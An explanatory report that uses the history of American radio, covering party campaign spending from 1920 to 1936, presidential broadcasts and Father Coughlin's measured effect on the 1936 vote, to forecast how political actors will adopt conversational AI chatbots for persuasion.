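# Forecasting political actors' adoption of conversational AI from the history of radio

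## The two media, and how a past case yields a forecast

Radio broadcasting began in the United States in 1920 and reached most American homes within about fifteen years. Parties, governments and demagogues (politicians or broadcasters outside the main parties who build a following by inflaming grievances) all used it to win people over, though some took it up faster than others. Meanwhile, lawmakers wrote rules for it. Conversational AI (chatbots) is software that holds conversations in writing or speech using a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text. OpenAI made it a mass product with ChatGPT in late 2022, and political campaigns began trying it soon afterwards.

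How much can the history of radio help us forecast how soon, how widely and with what effect political actors will use chatbots to persuade people? The comparison is tempting partly because radio raised much the same hopes and fears. *Radio*, a public-radio history of the medium (Smith, 2014), describes commentators who expected a national town meeting on the air and others who feared that hypnotised audiences would fall for fascism or communism. Smith judges that the most dramatic of these expectations never fully came true, but that judgment covers only the United States, and radio's history in Germany was different.

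### Forecasting from older cases

Forecasters with little direct evidence about something new often start from similar past cases. Suppose a firm launches a dental scanner and wants to know whether half of all dental practices will own one within five years. Besides studying the scanner's merits, it could look up five earlier devices that dentists bought and find that they took 4, 7, 8, 9 and 12 years to reach half of practices. Those five devices are the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. The base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in those cases. Here, one device in five reached half of practices within five years, a base rate of 20%, and the median time was eight years. An adoption curve shows the share of practices that owned a device each year, and it usually climbs slowly, then steeply, then flattens. If the scanner reaches 10% of practices in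 its second year and the older devices needed four years to get that far, the firm has reason to shorten its eight-year estimate.

The main difficulty is choosing the reference class. If the firm drops the two slowest devices because both forced dentists to rebuild their plumbing, the base rate jumps to one in three, though nobody has learned anything new about the scanner. This problem is severe for radio, which is a single medium, and the actors who adopted it make up only a handful of cases that are hardly independent of one another. A class that small can support a range of years and a rough order of events, but not a precise probability.

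### Radio's audience

A radio station is a transmitter licensed to broadcast to the area around it. A network is a company that feeds the same programme to many stations at once, so one speaker can address the whole country in an evening. Smith's account starts with KDKA in Pittsburgh, the first commercially licensed American station. It broadcast the presidential election returns in November 1920, when almost no one owned a radio. The number of stations grew from five in 1921 to 500 by 1924, and by 1932 the two big networks, NBC and CBS, were well established.

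The share of American homes with a radio was under 1% in 1922, 16% in 1926, 45.8% in 1930 and 67.3% in 1935. By the start of 1938 it was 83%, or 26.7 million of 32 million homes, according to *Statistics of Radio* (Caldwell, 1939). Caldwell, who edited the trade magazine *Radio Today*, also gives annual counts, which supply figures for the presidential election years.

| Election year | Homes with a radio | Rough share of all homes |
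|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost none | about 0% |
| 1924 | 2.5 million | 9% |
| 1928 | 7.5 million | 25% |
| 1932 | 16.8 million | 55% |
| 1936 | 24.6 million | 78% |

The percentages in the table are estimates. Caldwell gives the total number of homes only for 1938 and 1939. For 1930, Caldwell's 12.0 million radio homes and Smith's ownership rate of just over 40% imply a total of about 30 million, and the table assumes steady growth before 1930 and between 1930 and 1938. Smith's rate is lower than the 45.8% above, most likely because the census counted radios during 1930 and Americans bought 3.8 million more sets before the year ended. For the 1920s there are only trade estimates, so the 1924 share could easily be wrong by several points.

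Radio ownership also varied much more by place than national figures show. According to the 1930 census results in museum.tv's encyclopaedia entry *Audience*, half of urban families had a set but only 21% of farm families did, and 63% of homes in New Jersey had one compared with 5% in Mississippi. A politician on the air that year was therefore reaching mostly people in towns, and very few in the rural South. Families with a set used it heavily. In interviews with some 18,000 families in 1928, and again in 1929–30, the psychologist Daniel Starch's firm found that 80% listened daily, for about two and a half hours a day.

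### The chatbot audience

Chatbots have spread much faster than radio did. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 U.S. adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Roughly a quarter used chatbots every day. Pew's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) puts the share who use them at all at 49%, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the question in between, so some of that rise may come from the wording. Chatbot use varies by age, as radio listening varied by place. ChatGPT is used by 57% of adults under 50 and 28% of older adults.

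Radio passed 50% of households around 1931, about eleven years after KDKA's first broadcast. Chatbots came within a percentage point of 50% of adults in a little over three years, by Pew's count. The units differ because a whole household shared a radio, while Pew counts individuals.

A forecaster can therefore compare chatbots with radio by years since launch or by audience size. By years since launch, chatbots at the end of 2026 are where radio was at the end of 1924. By audience size, they are where radio was in about 1931, when it was already an established part of national politics. If parties need several campaigns to learn a new medium, whatever the size of its audience, the 1924 comparison is the right one and routine use is still some way off. If parties adopt a medium once its audience is large enough, routine use should begin about now.

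Chatbot use may not keep rising as radio's did. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 5% of adults who don't use chatbots thought it highly likely that they would start within a year, and another 16% thought it somewhat likely. If all of them did, about 60% of adults would use chatbots. Radio spread from half of homes to 83% in about seven years, despite the Depression.

### How many people ask chatbots about elections

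Surveys seem to contradict each other on how many adults use chatbots for political information, rather than for any purpose. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of the 5,273 adults Pew surveyed in mid-October 2026 were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. Less than three weeks earlier, AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 21% of 2,140 adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

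The margins of error, 1.5 and 2.9 points, are too small to explain a 13-point gap, but the difference in wording probably can. Pew asked what people were doing, while AP-NORC also counted those who planned to do something, and people plan more than they do. Pew also named chatbots, while AP-NORC asked about AI, which respondents might take to include the AI summaries above search results. Six in ten adults read those summaries, more than use chatbots. A May poll in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) used another wording and got a figure between the two, with 15% of registered voters planning to seek political information from chatbots.

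The gap recurs on a narrower question. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news summary of the Pew survey, reports that 40% of the people who used chatbots for the election, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. AP-NORC found that 10% had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. The ratio is again roughly one to three, which suggests that the gap comes from the questions rather than an unlucky sample. The 8% figure is the better estimate of what people actually do, and the 21% is closer to a ceiling.

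Logs of real conversations help a little. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that 5 to 18% of queries in two datasets were political. One dataset came from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and the other from ChatGPT users who had donated their conversations. Neither group is representative of the public. Most of the political questions were requests for plain facts, such as the date of the election, which offer little opportunity for persuasion.

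### Four measurements

Comparing a party's use of radio in 1928 with a campaign chatbot in 2026 requires only the same four facts about each.

The audience at first political use is the share of homes or adults who had the medium when a political actor first used it to win support. The adoption lag is the time from an actor's first political use of the medium to its routine use, when the actor uses it as a matter of course and budgets for it. Each actor has its own adoption lag. The rule lag is the time from the first political use of the medium by anyone to the first binding rule on that use, not counting voluntary pledges.

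The remaining measurement, the effect on opinion, is the hardest to get. Dates can be looked up, but measuring an effect requires comparing people who received the message with similar people who did not. Smith notes that social scientists from the 1940s onward were still debating whether radio changed votes or only reinforced listeners' existing opinions. Researchers who have made such comparisons report the effects in different units. A percentage point measures the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 40% to 42% is two percentage points. A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread, which allows effects on different scales to be compared. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is a tenth of a point.

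The persuasion rate corrects for two things that a raw difference in percentages leaves out, namely that not everyone receives a message and that some of those who do were already convinced. It is the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whom it moves to the intended view or act:

persuasion rate = (difference in support) ÷ (difference in exposure × share not already convinced)

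For example, half the adults in one town might hear a series of speeches for a new tax, and 43% of all adults there end up supporting it. In a similar town, nobody hears the speeches, and support is 40%. The difference in support is 3 points, the difference in exposure is 50 points, and 60% of people would not have supported the tax without the speeches. The rate is therefore 0.03 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6), or 10%. The speeches won over one in ten of the listeners who would not otherwise have supported the tax, even though support differed by only 3 points between the towns.

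### From one listener to the electorate

A high persuasion rate can still leave an election untouched if few people receive the message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, build on the political scientist John Zaller's point that a voter must receive a message before accepting it. For a medium that people have to talk to, it helps to split the receiving in two:

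effect on the electorate = share reached × share of those who engage × shift among those who engage

Suppose a campaign in a country of 10 million voters advertises its chatbot to 40% of them, 2% of those start a conversation, and the conversation shifts their support by 10 percentage points. The campaign gains 0.4 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.08 of a percentage point, which is 8,000 voters. If a rival's radio speech reaches 25% of voters, half of them listen, and it shifts those listeners by one point, the rival gains 12,500 voters, more than the chatbot wins, even though the speech is a tenth as persuasive per person.

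Real numbers are close to the invented ones. Chen and colleagues ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw them, 73 (0.9%) had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield about 1.1 million conversations. If each conversation produced a lasting shift of 5 points, that would mean 57,000 votes, or roughly one for every 2,300 people who saw the advertisement. They think this may be an upper bound, because a university ran the advertisements and people respond better to universities. The models they used are long out of date, and stronger ones may well produce a bigger shift, but a stronger model would not by itself raise the 0.9%.

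A company that owns a popular chatbot starts from a better position because its users are already there. In a Pew survey, 15% of chatbot users said they were looking for election information, an engagement rate about seventeen times the advertisement's. If chatbot owners could move all of those people, who make up 8% of adults, by 2 points in one direction, they would shift the whole adult population by 0.16 of a point, enough to decide only a very close race. Stealth persuasion, which means slipping arguments into conversations about other things, may still miss many of the other 85%. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried it on people they paid to chat at least ten times a week, and for 40% of them the subject never came up in the full eight weeks.

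## American parties on radio, 1920 to 1936

The Republicans and Democrats are the best-documented case of political actors adopting radio, because they fought a presidential election every four years and someone usually tracked their spending. *Radio, Television and American Politics* (Chester, 1969) follows both parties' broadcasts and spending from one election to the next.

### First broadcasts, 1920 to 1924

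In 1920 neither party used radio to win votes, and KDKA's election-night broadcast reached perhaps 500 to 1,000 listeners, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Election Coverage*. Politicians began speaking on radio a year later. On 5 November 1921, President Warren Harding spoke over a new high-power station on Long Island, in an address aimed more at the world than at voters, and New York Mayor John Hylan gave his first radio address the next day. In March 1922 Senator Harry New of Indiana spoke by radio from Washington to constituents at home, and the *New York Times* concluded that campaigning by radio was feasible.

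The parties went on the air in 1924, when stations carried the national conventions at which delegates choose presidential candidates. The Republicans quickly nominated Calvin Coolidge, who had become president when Harding died. The Democrats, meeting at Madison Square Garden in New York, needed 15 days and 103 ballots. Eighteen stations, joined by telephone cable, carried the proceedings (Dedi, 1975, *Radio and Politics*). Listeners heard a bitter fight over the Ku Klux Klan and a long deadlock between Alfred Smith, a Catholic who opposed the ban on alcohol, and William McAdoo, a Protestant who supported it. They also heard more than a hundred roll calls begin with Alabama casting its 24 votes for Oscar Underwood. William Jennings Bryan, the party's great orator of the 1890s, repeatedly lost the radio audience by wandering about the platform. The delegates finally compromised on John W.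 Davis, a Wall Street lawyer.

Chester calls the broadcast a disaster for the Democrats, and the *New Republic* suspected as much at the time, but the only evidence is the opinion of commentators. Newspapers would have reported a fifteen-day deadlock anyway, and the party's deep division over the Klan was a problem unrelated to radio. By 1932, Dedi notes, convention managers were scheduling important speeches for the hours when most people were listening, although the speeches got no shorter.

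In the campaign that followed, the Republicans spent $120,000 on radio and the Democrats $40,000. The *New Republic* estimated that listeners heard Republican speakers three or four times as often as Democratic ones, which fits the difference in spending. The Republicans had thought harder about the medium. In a memorandum on radio for the party's speakers' bureau, Bliss Albro advised keeping speeches to ten minutes at most, and preferably five, and saving the "big push" until close to election day. Coolidge stayed in Washington and spoke by radio instead of touring, and a record 26 stations carried the last speech of the campaign. Davis travelled by train. Thirteen stations carried his acceptance speech, but heavy rain spoiled the sound.

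The Republicans opened their own station at their eastern headquarters in New York. It broadcast morning, noon and night from 21 October until election day, with talks such as "Vicissitudes of a Practical Politician". Officials of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which made radio sets and ran stations, suggested limiting political speeches to fifteen minutes each and one hour a day.

Chester mentions no later station run by either main party before 1936. Once networks existed, a party had little need for its own station because it could buy an hour of national airtime. Those who kept running stations were mostly individual politicians, such as Senator Arthur Capper in Kansas, and groups that had trouble buying time elsewhere, such as the Socialists with WEVD in New York and the Chicago unions with WCFL. In 1924, the third-party candidate Robert La Follette had already complained of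 discrimination in access to airtime.

Radio probably gained more from the 1924 campaign than the parties did. Weeks (1962), in *Order Out of Chaos*, describes the campaign as the proving ground for linking stations coast to coast by long-distance telephone lines, which many engineers had doubted was possible. National advertisers watched the experiment and soon turned to radio, which gave the networks a paying business. The parties became customers too.

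### Paying for time, 1928 and 1932

In 1928 stations began charging presidential candidates for airtime once they had accepted their nominations. The Democrats spent $650,000 on radio, 18% of their national committee's expenses, and the Republicans spent $435,000, or 10%. With local broadcasts included, the two parties' total was closer to $2 million than to $1 million. Smith, now the Democratic candidate, spoke often and used an expensive national hookup every time. Herbert Hoover, the Republican, spoke less often and rather flatly. Hoover also looked down while speaking, so the campaign staff raised the microphone to force his head up.

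The formats also changed. A Republican group called the Minute Men prepared thirty talks of five minutes each on the main points of the campaign, and had people whom listeners already knew, perhaps the butcher or the grocer, read them over 174 local stations. The party could control the argument while each town heard it from a neighbour. The Democrats preferred entertainment, with stars of the stage and concert hall and a radio play about Smith's life that CBS broadcast in October. Smith also matched subjects to places, talking about farm policy in Omaha and Prohibition in Milwaukee.

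The parties also used radio to raise money. In 1928 the Republicans raised nearly $50,000 by asking for it on the air, with gifts from $1 to $350, according to *Political Parties Using Radio In Appeals for Contributions* (1932), a report in the trade magazine *Broadcasting*. In 1932, when the Depression had left both parties short of money, the Republicans set up a Radio League with memberships at $5 and $10, and the Democratic candidate, Franklin Roosevelt, asked listeners directly for donations. By then both parties openly planned to make radio their main outlet for publicity. The president of the southern newspaper publishers' association wrote to both party chairmen to complain that radio was getting the money.

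Sources differ on how much the parties spent on radio in 1932. Broadcasting's *Lafount Urges Broadcasters to Adopt Liberal Policy for Political Candidates* (1932) forecast in September that each party would spend about $250,000, but four years later the magazine put the figure at roughly $500,000 each. Overacker's *Campaign Funds in the Presidential Election of 1936* (1937) gives $551,972 for the Republicans, more than 20% of their funds, and $343,415 for the Democrats, more than 17% of theirs. Overacker's figures are preferable. Radio was the largest item in the Democrats' budget, even though the party had cut its plans for lack of cash. Both parties took nearly four years to pay off their debts to the broadcasters.

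### Series, dramas and recordings in 1936

In August 1936 the radio trade expected another large rise in campaign spending. Broadcasting's *Radio Bears Brunt of Political Campaigns* (1936) described $1 million per party as probably too low an estimate once state and local broadcasts were counted, and reported that the Democrats planned to spend at least $750,000 nationally. On the eve of the election the Heinl Radio Business Letter (1936), an industry newsletter, put the Republican National Committee's radio spending at $800,000 and the Democratic committee's at $500,000.

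Both sums are preliminary, but NBC's figures support the ratio between them. Counting time already booked for the last two weeks, the Republicans had bought about $365,000 of time from NBC and the Democrats about $230,000, the same ratio of 1.6 to 1. The total for all parties and all levels of government was close to $2 million. The August forecast was fairly good for the campaign as a whole but too high for the two national committees, especially the Democrats, who spent about a third less than they had planned.

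| Year | Republican radio spending | Democratic radio spending | Republican network hours | Democratic network hours | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | $120,000 | $40,000 | no figure | no figure | Republican |
| 1928 | $435,000 | $650,000 | 42½ | 52½ | Republican |
| 1932 | $552,000 | $343,000 | 73 | 51½ | Democratic |
| 1936 | about $800,000 | about $500,000 | 97½ | 70 | Democratic |

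The Democrats bought nearly as many hours of airtime in 1932 as in 1928 for about half the money. The networks gave both parties a 15% rebate in 1932, but that explains only a small part of the drop. Spending is therefore a poor guide to how much listeners heard, and hours are a better one.

By 1936 the parties were buying time as commercial advertisers did, in regular slots on thirteen-week contracts, partly because they feared that displacing popular programmes would annoy listeners, as Broadcasting (1936) reported in the same August issue. The Democrats paid $36,000 for a quarter of an hour every Tuesday on 23 stations. The Republicans put the commentator William Hard on the air five nights a week until the eve of the election. Both parties left much of the South out of their hookups, the Republicans because they did not want to pay for listeners they could not win. Both also broadcast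 in foreign languages, perhaps 2,000 times between them. The Republicans used 29 languages, in broadcasts ranging from hundred-word advertisements to half-hour talks.

The Republicans were the more inventive party in 1936, perhaps because their candidate, Governor Alfred Landon of Kansas, was a dull speaker. In January they launched *Liberty at the Crossroads*, a series of sketches attacking Roosevelt's New Deal programmes, with a cast that included Thomas Jefferson, two farmers and the Voice of Doom. NBC and CBS both refused it. According to Broadcasting (1950), the networks did not sell time for political programmes before the conventions and also doubted whether political arguments should be dramatised. The party placed the series on individual stations instead.

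The strangest Republican broadcast was a debate with recordings of Roosevelt. Ben Pratt, who ran it for the party, described it in a letter to the Heinl newsletter. A record manufacturer had kept discs of Roosevelt's speeches. Pratt's colleague Henry Rahmel, a radio engineer, copied excerpts from the 1932 acceptance speech and the 1933 inaugural address onto new discs, leaving gaps for replies written by Senator Arthur Vandenberg. On 17 October Vandenberg stood at a microphone in Chicago, in front of a draped loudspeaker, and answered the excerpts as they played. CBS, which had a rule against recordings, learned of the plan about fifteen minutes beforehand. It kept the programme off its network for the first few minutes, then relented. Of the 66 stations due to carry the programme, 23 did, 21 cut it off and the rest wavered. Pratt argued that playing a man's own words was the fairest way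 to quote him, while the Democrats called it a dirty campaign.

Dedi, who studied the campaigns from 1928 to 1948, found that parties relied throughout on ordinary speeches, broadcast from wherever the candidate happened to be, more than on these experiments. Candidates also kept touring, despite many forecasts that radio would end the practice. Roosevelt spent a month on the road in 1936 and gave 23 formal speeches.

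### Presidents on the air

Presidents took to radio faster than their parties, since they could get airtime free and did not have to wait for an election. Coolidge gave the first broadcast message to Congress in December 1923 and then spoke on the air about once a month until the 1924 convention. About 21 stations carried the 1925 inauguration to perhaps 15 million listeners. That year Coolidge spoke an average of 9,000 words a month over the radio in formal speeches, but he saw no need to address the country regularly by radio and said newspaper reporters did that job well enough.

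Hoover made 95 broadcasts in his one term as president, nine fewer than Roosevelt made in his first term, but the content differed greatly. Chester examined the 21 broadcast addresses in one edition of Hoover's state papers and judged 12 of them little more than greetings to organizations such as the YMCA. Only three addressed the nation at large. When a supporter suggested in the depths of the Depression that he speak on the air for ten minutes every week, Hoover replied that radio was hardly suited to anything except generalities.

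Roosevelt's fireside chats, by contrast, explained government policy to people at home in plain language. The first came in March 1933, the day before the government began to reopen the banks after a nationwide closure, and in it Roosevelt asked people not to rush to withdraw their money. The ratings firm Crossley estimated that this address reached 64% of the radios in use, a record at the time. Most of the chats reported on what the government was doing, and few asked for support for a particular bill. They lasted about half an hour on average. Roosevelt gave only 28 in twelve years, eight of them in his first term. He limited the number deliberately, believing that the public would tire of hearing "the highest note in the scale" over and over. In 1934 the White House even asked the *March of Time* programme to stop imitating his voice.

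Roosevelt also had a practical reason to prefer radio, which let him reach voters without going through newspaper editors. White House spokesmen said that newspapers with 85% of big-city circulation opposed the New Deal, according to Broadcasting (1936). The line between governing and campaigning on radio was unclear. In 1936 the Los Angeles station KFI refused to carry a fireside chat for free, saying that it was political and the party should pay. When the Democrats next bought time on NBC's main network for a Roosevelt speech, they bought every station except KFI and paid a rival Los Angeles station instead, Variety (1936) reported.

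### Did more radio bring more votes?

The party with more airtime won the presidential election in 1924. Chester finds that the party with more airtime lost each of the next four. The Democrats bought more hours in 1928, and the Republicans bought more in 1932 and 1936. The Republicans outspent the Democrats again in 1940, by a smaller margin. Chester argues that if the first three defeats are evidence of anything, it is that the quality of radio speeches matters more than the quantity.

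The record does not support even that much, because other things decided those elections. In 1928, Smith's religion and his opposition to Prohibition lost the Democrats many votes in the South, and Chester doubts that even the best radio technique would have won them back. By 1932 the Depression had made a Democratic victory almost inevitable. Airtime also depended on how much money a party could raise and perhaps on how worried it was. If a party buys more time because it is losing, radio will look useless even if every broadcast helps.

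Results as lopsided as these would hide a modest effect from radio. If the Republicans' extra airtime in 1932 moved one voter in a hundred from Roosevelt to Hoover, it moved about 390,000 people, an excellent return on the $209,000 by which the Republicans outspent the Democrats. Without that airtime, Roosevelt would then have won by about 7.8 million votes instead of about 7 million. Anyone comparing airtime with results would still have counted 1932 as a failure for radio.

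Paid network time is also a doubtful measure of exposure, because it leaves out free airtime. Roosevelt's 104 broadcasts in his first term would come to 52 hours if they averaged half an hour, as the fireside chats did, while the Republicans' lead in paid network time in 1936 was 27½ hours. Some of the 104 were probably campaign speeches that the party had paid for, and most came long before the campaign, but cabinet members and Democratic members of Congress were also constantly on the air. The Democrats very probably had more total airtime, paid and free, than the Republicans between 1933 and 1936, and they won the 1936 election.

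The losing streak also looks less impressive in a longer series. The two parties spent about the same on radio in 1944, and in 1948 the Democrats spent more and won. Leaving out 1944, the party with more radio exposure lost four of the six elections from 1924 to 1948. If airtime made no difference and each result were a coin toss, four or more losses in six would happen about a third of the time.

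The opposite claim, that radio won elections for Roosevelt, was popular at the time. *The Truth About The Radio* (1937) claimed that radio conclusively defeated the press on election day 1936. Only 26% of newspapers by circulation supported Roosevelt that year, yet he beat Landon by 27.8 million votes to 16.7 million, which made the claim plausible. But Chester lists a dozen earlier presidents who won against newspaper opposition, most of them long before radio. Harry Truman won in 1948 with only 10% newspaper support, and Adlai Stevenson lost in 1952 with 11%. Roosevelt's landslide may be better evidence that newspaper endorsements were weak than that radio was strong.

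In a poll by the American Institute of Public Opinion, 14% of Roosevelt's voters in 1936, and the same share of Landon's, said that campaign speeches had decided their vote. If they were right, speeches brought Roosevelt about 3.9 million votes and Landon 2.3 million. The difference of 1.6 million is a small part of Roosevelt's 11-million lead. But people are poor judges of why they voted as they did, and the question covered all speeches, including those heard in person. It is also odd that the two shares were equal, since Roosevelt was such a good speaker and Landon such a poor one.

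Listeners also differed from voters as a whole. Polls during Roosevelt's second term found that the people most likely to listen to the president were those who already supported him. People with no firm view were the least likely to tune in to a broadcast by Hugo Black, a Roosevelt appointee to the Supreme Court.

### The four measurements

| Measurement | Parties | Presidents |
|---|---|---|
| Audience at first political use | about 9% of homes (1924) | under 1% of homes (1921) |
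| Adoption lag | four years (1924 to 1928) | about two years (1921 to 1923) |
| Rule lag | between five and six years (1921 to 1927) | the same |
| Effect on opinion | unknown | unknown |

The length of the parties' adoption lag depends on what counts as routine use. By 1928 both national committees were buying network time throughout the campaign and spending at least a tenth of their budgets on it, which meets the definition. A stricter test, that radio be the main outlet for publicity, would move the date to 1932 and double the lag to eight years. No date in between is possible because presidential elections took place every four years. The choice of date also matters for testing whether parties wait for an audience, since the share of homes with a radio more than doubled between 1928 and 1932.

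The rule lag runs from November 1921, when Harding and Hylan broadcast, to the Radio Act of 1927, which required a station that gave time to one candidate to offer the same opportunity to that candidate's rivals. In 1925 a New York judge temporarily barred political use of the radio, ending Hylan's broadcasts, but the order arose from a local dispute and set no general rule.

The effect on opinion stays unknown because Chester's evidence includes no comparison group, and so yields no persuasion rate for any of these campaigns.

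## Father Coughlin and other demagogues on American radio

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest from a Detroit suburb, was the best-known demagogue on American radio. An economist has measured his effect on votes, which is not the case for the parties. Coughlin held no office and had no national network behind him after 1931, so his career also shows how fast an outsider could take up radio and how long it took anyone to stop him.

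### From a parish to a private network, 1926 to 1932

In 1926 Coughlin became pastor of a new parish in Royal Oak, Michigan, which had a 600-seat church, about 25 families and a loan of at least $79,000 to repay. According to *Father Coughlin and the New Deal* (Tull, 1965), Leo Fitzpatrick, who managed the Detroit station WJR, offered free airtime, and Coughlin paid only $58 a week for the telephone line. Tull dates the first broadcast to 3 October, while *Radio Priest* (Warren, 1996) dates it two weeks later. The early talks were mostly for children. Coughlin said he went on the air because the Ku Klux Klan had burned a cross on the church lawn, and many biographies repeat the story. Warren found no trace of it in the local newspapers, and the supposed cross, which a collector showed Warren, had no scorch marks.

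For three years, WJR was the only station that carried Coughlin. In the autumn of 1929 he added stations in Chicago and Cincinnati, and by 1930 CBS was selling him time on its national network. He made his first plainly political broadcast, an attack on Soviet communism, on 12 January 1930. That autumn, as the Depression deepened, he turned to wages and unemployment. Listeners paid a dollar a year to join his Radio League.

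CBS, which sold Coughlin his airtime, soon had doubts about him. On the eve of his broadcast of 4 January 1931, a vice president telephoned to ask him to drop anything objectionable from a planned talk on the Treaty of Versailles. Coughlin promised to speak on a different subject, then spent the whole programme accusing CBS of censorship. Estimates of the protest mail run as high as 1.25 million letters. He gave the Versailles speech a week later. In April CBS eased him off the network by introducing a religious programme on which different faiths took turns, free of charge. NBC refused to sell him time.

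CBS had removed Coughlin from its stations, but it could not stop independent stations from selling him airtime, so he built his own network. Fitzpatrick and a New York station manager leased telephone lines and signed up eleven stations. By the autumn of 1932 the network had 26 stations, from Maine to Colorado, and cost $14,000 a week, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Father Charles E. Coughlin*. Donations from listeners paid for it.

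The usual estimate of Coughlin's weekly audience in the mid-1930s, 30 million, is probably too high. In an April 1938 Gallup poll, 27.5% of respondents said they had listened to him regularly before the 1936 election. That share of all Americans, including children, would be about 35 million people, but Gallup interviewed only adults, and the same share of adults is roughly 22 million. Coughlin's own newspaper, *Social Justice*, gave 12 to 15 million as a conservative estimate in March 1936. Even 12 million was a large audience for a man who bought airtime station by station.

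### For Roosevelt, then against him

Coughlin had blamed Hoover for the Depression, and in 1933 he told listeners that the choice was "Roosevelt or ruin". He expected the new president to follow his advice on money and banking, and perhaps to treat him as a counsellor, but Roosevelt did neither. On 11 November 1934 Coughlin founded the National Union for Social Justice to press for his own programme, which included a government-owned central bank and a guaranteed annual wage. On 27 January 1935 he attacked Roosevelt's plan to join the World Court, and Congress received some 200,000 protests. The Museum of Broadcast Communications considers them a key reason the plan failed, though the Hearst newspapers and Senator Huey Long of Louisiana also campaigned against it.

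By 1936 Coughlin's slogan was "Roosevelt and ruin". The appendix to *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, a study by the economist Tianyi Wang, counts every reference to Roosevelt in his surviving transcripts from 1933 and 1936. About two-thirds were favourable and none hostile in 1933, but by 1936 almost 80% were hostile and none favourable. That summer Coughlin helped to found the Union Party, which ran William Lemke, a North Dakota congressman, for president.

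### Using hills to measure persuasion

Strong radio signals were most common near big cities, which had their own politics, so comparing Roosevelt's vote in places that heard Coughlin with his vote elsewhere would be weak evidence of Coughlin's influence. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) addressed this problem by using differences in signal strength caused by terrain. The dissertation behind the article, *Technology, Media, and Political Change* (Wang, 2020), explains the method step by step.

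Wang first found the location, frequency, power and height of the 33 transmitters that carried Coughlin in 1936. Wang then used engineering software to predict two signals for each county, one over the real landscape and one over an imaginary smooth earth. The smooth-earth signal depends only on the transmitters and their distance from the county. If two counties have the same smooth-earth signal but different real-landscape signals, the terrain between them and the transmitters causes the difference. For example, if two counties are 90 miles from the same transmitter but a ridge blocks the signal to one, people there hear mostly crackle while people in the other hear Coughlin clearly. Because the ridge lies outside the county, it should have little other effect on how people there vote.

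Wang compared counties only with others in the same state and adjusted for each county's terrain, 1930 census profile and past votes. The main analysis covers 1,978 counties and leaves out eleven southern states, where Coughlin had no stations and few Catholics lived.

A one-standard-deviation increase in the strength of Coughlin's radio signal, roughly the difference between a county with average reception and one with better reception than five in six counties, cut Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by 2.4 percentage points. Landon, the Republican, gained 2.0 of those points. In the most Catholic quarter of counties, the same increase cut Roosevelt's share by 3.4 points. When the South is included, the overall estimate falls to 1.4 points and is no longer clearly different from zero.

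Several checks support the main result. Counties with strong Coughlin signals in 1936 had not voted unusually in the previous four presidential elections. Signals from NBC and CBS stations that did not carry Coughlin made no difference, so radio in general was not the cause.

As another check, Wang used Coughlin's turn against Roosevelt, comparing each county's vote in 1932 and 1936 to control for permanent differences between counties. Roosevelt's share fell by 1.5 points more for each standard deviation increase in signal strength, and by slightly more after further adjustments. This compares open attack in 1936 with no on-air endorsement in 1932, when Coughlin backed Roosevelt only in private and told him that a priest could not endorse a candidate. Coughlin had been blaming Hoover on the air, but the Democratic vote rose no faster between 1928 and 1932 in counties with strong signals.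 This suggests that his campaign against Hoover moved few votes, though the signal measure is based on the 1936 map of stations.

The well-served counties had more radios and less unemployment than the comparison predicts. Better-off voters were leaving Roosevelt in 1936 anyway, so these differences could explain part of his losses there. Wang adjusted for both, but a stricter test in the appendix deals with the problem better. It compares neighbouring counties in the same state with nearly identical smooth-earth signals but clearly different real ones. These neighbours had similar radio ownership and unemployment, and Roosevelt still did 2.1 points worse for each standard deviation of signal. Looser matching gives 1.5 to 1.7 points, so about two points is a fair summary.

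The gap grew to 3.7 points in 1944, four years after Coughlin's last broadcast. Wang takes this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. It might also mean that these counties were drifting away from Roosevelt for another reason, such as opposition to the war. If so, that reason could also explain part of the 1936 effect.

### A persuasion rate of 28%

To turn the two points into a persuasion rate, Wang needed to know how many more people listened where the signal was stronger. In the 1938 Gallup poll, listenership rose by 12.1 percentage points with each standard deviation of signal strength. Wang estimated that 70.7% of voters outside the South would have chosen Roosevelt without Coughlin.

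persuasion rate = 0.024 ÷ (0.121 × 0.707) = 28%

The standard error is 8.9 points, so the data are consistent with values from about 11% to 46%. Wang's list of earlier estimates includes 11.6% for Fox News between 1996 and 2000, 3 to 4% for Serbian nationalist radio heard across the border in Croatia, and 65% for an independent Russian television station in 1999. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang gave 6 to 20% as the typical range for news media.

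The interview also says that more than a quarter of listeners turned against Roosevelt, but the 28% leaves out listeners who already opposed him. The share of all listeners is one in five. If Coughlin had the same effect on all regular listeners outside the South, who were about 30% of adults there, Roosevelt lost about 6 points, or roughly 2.5 million votes. Wang's 70.7% implies a loss twice as large, since Roosevelt actually won 58.4% in these counties. Using the smaller loss would raise the persuasion rate only slightly, to about 31%.

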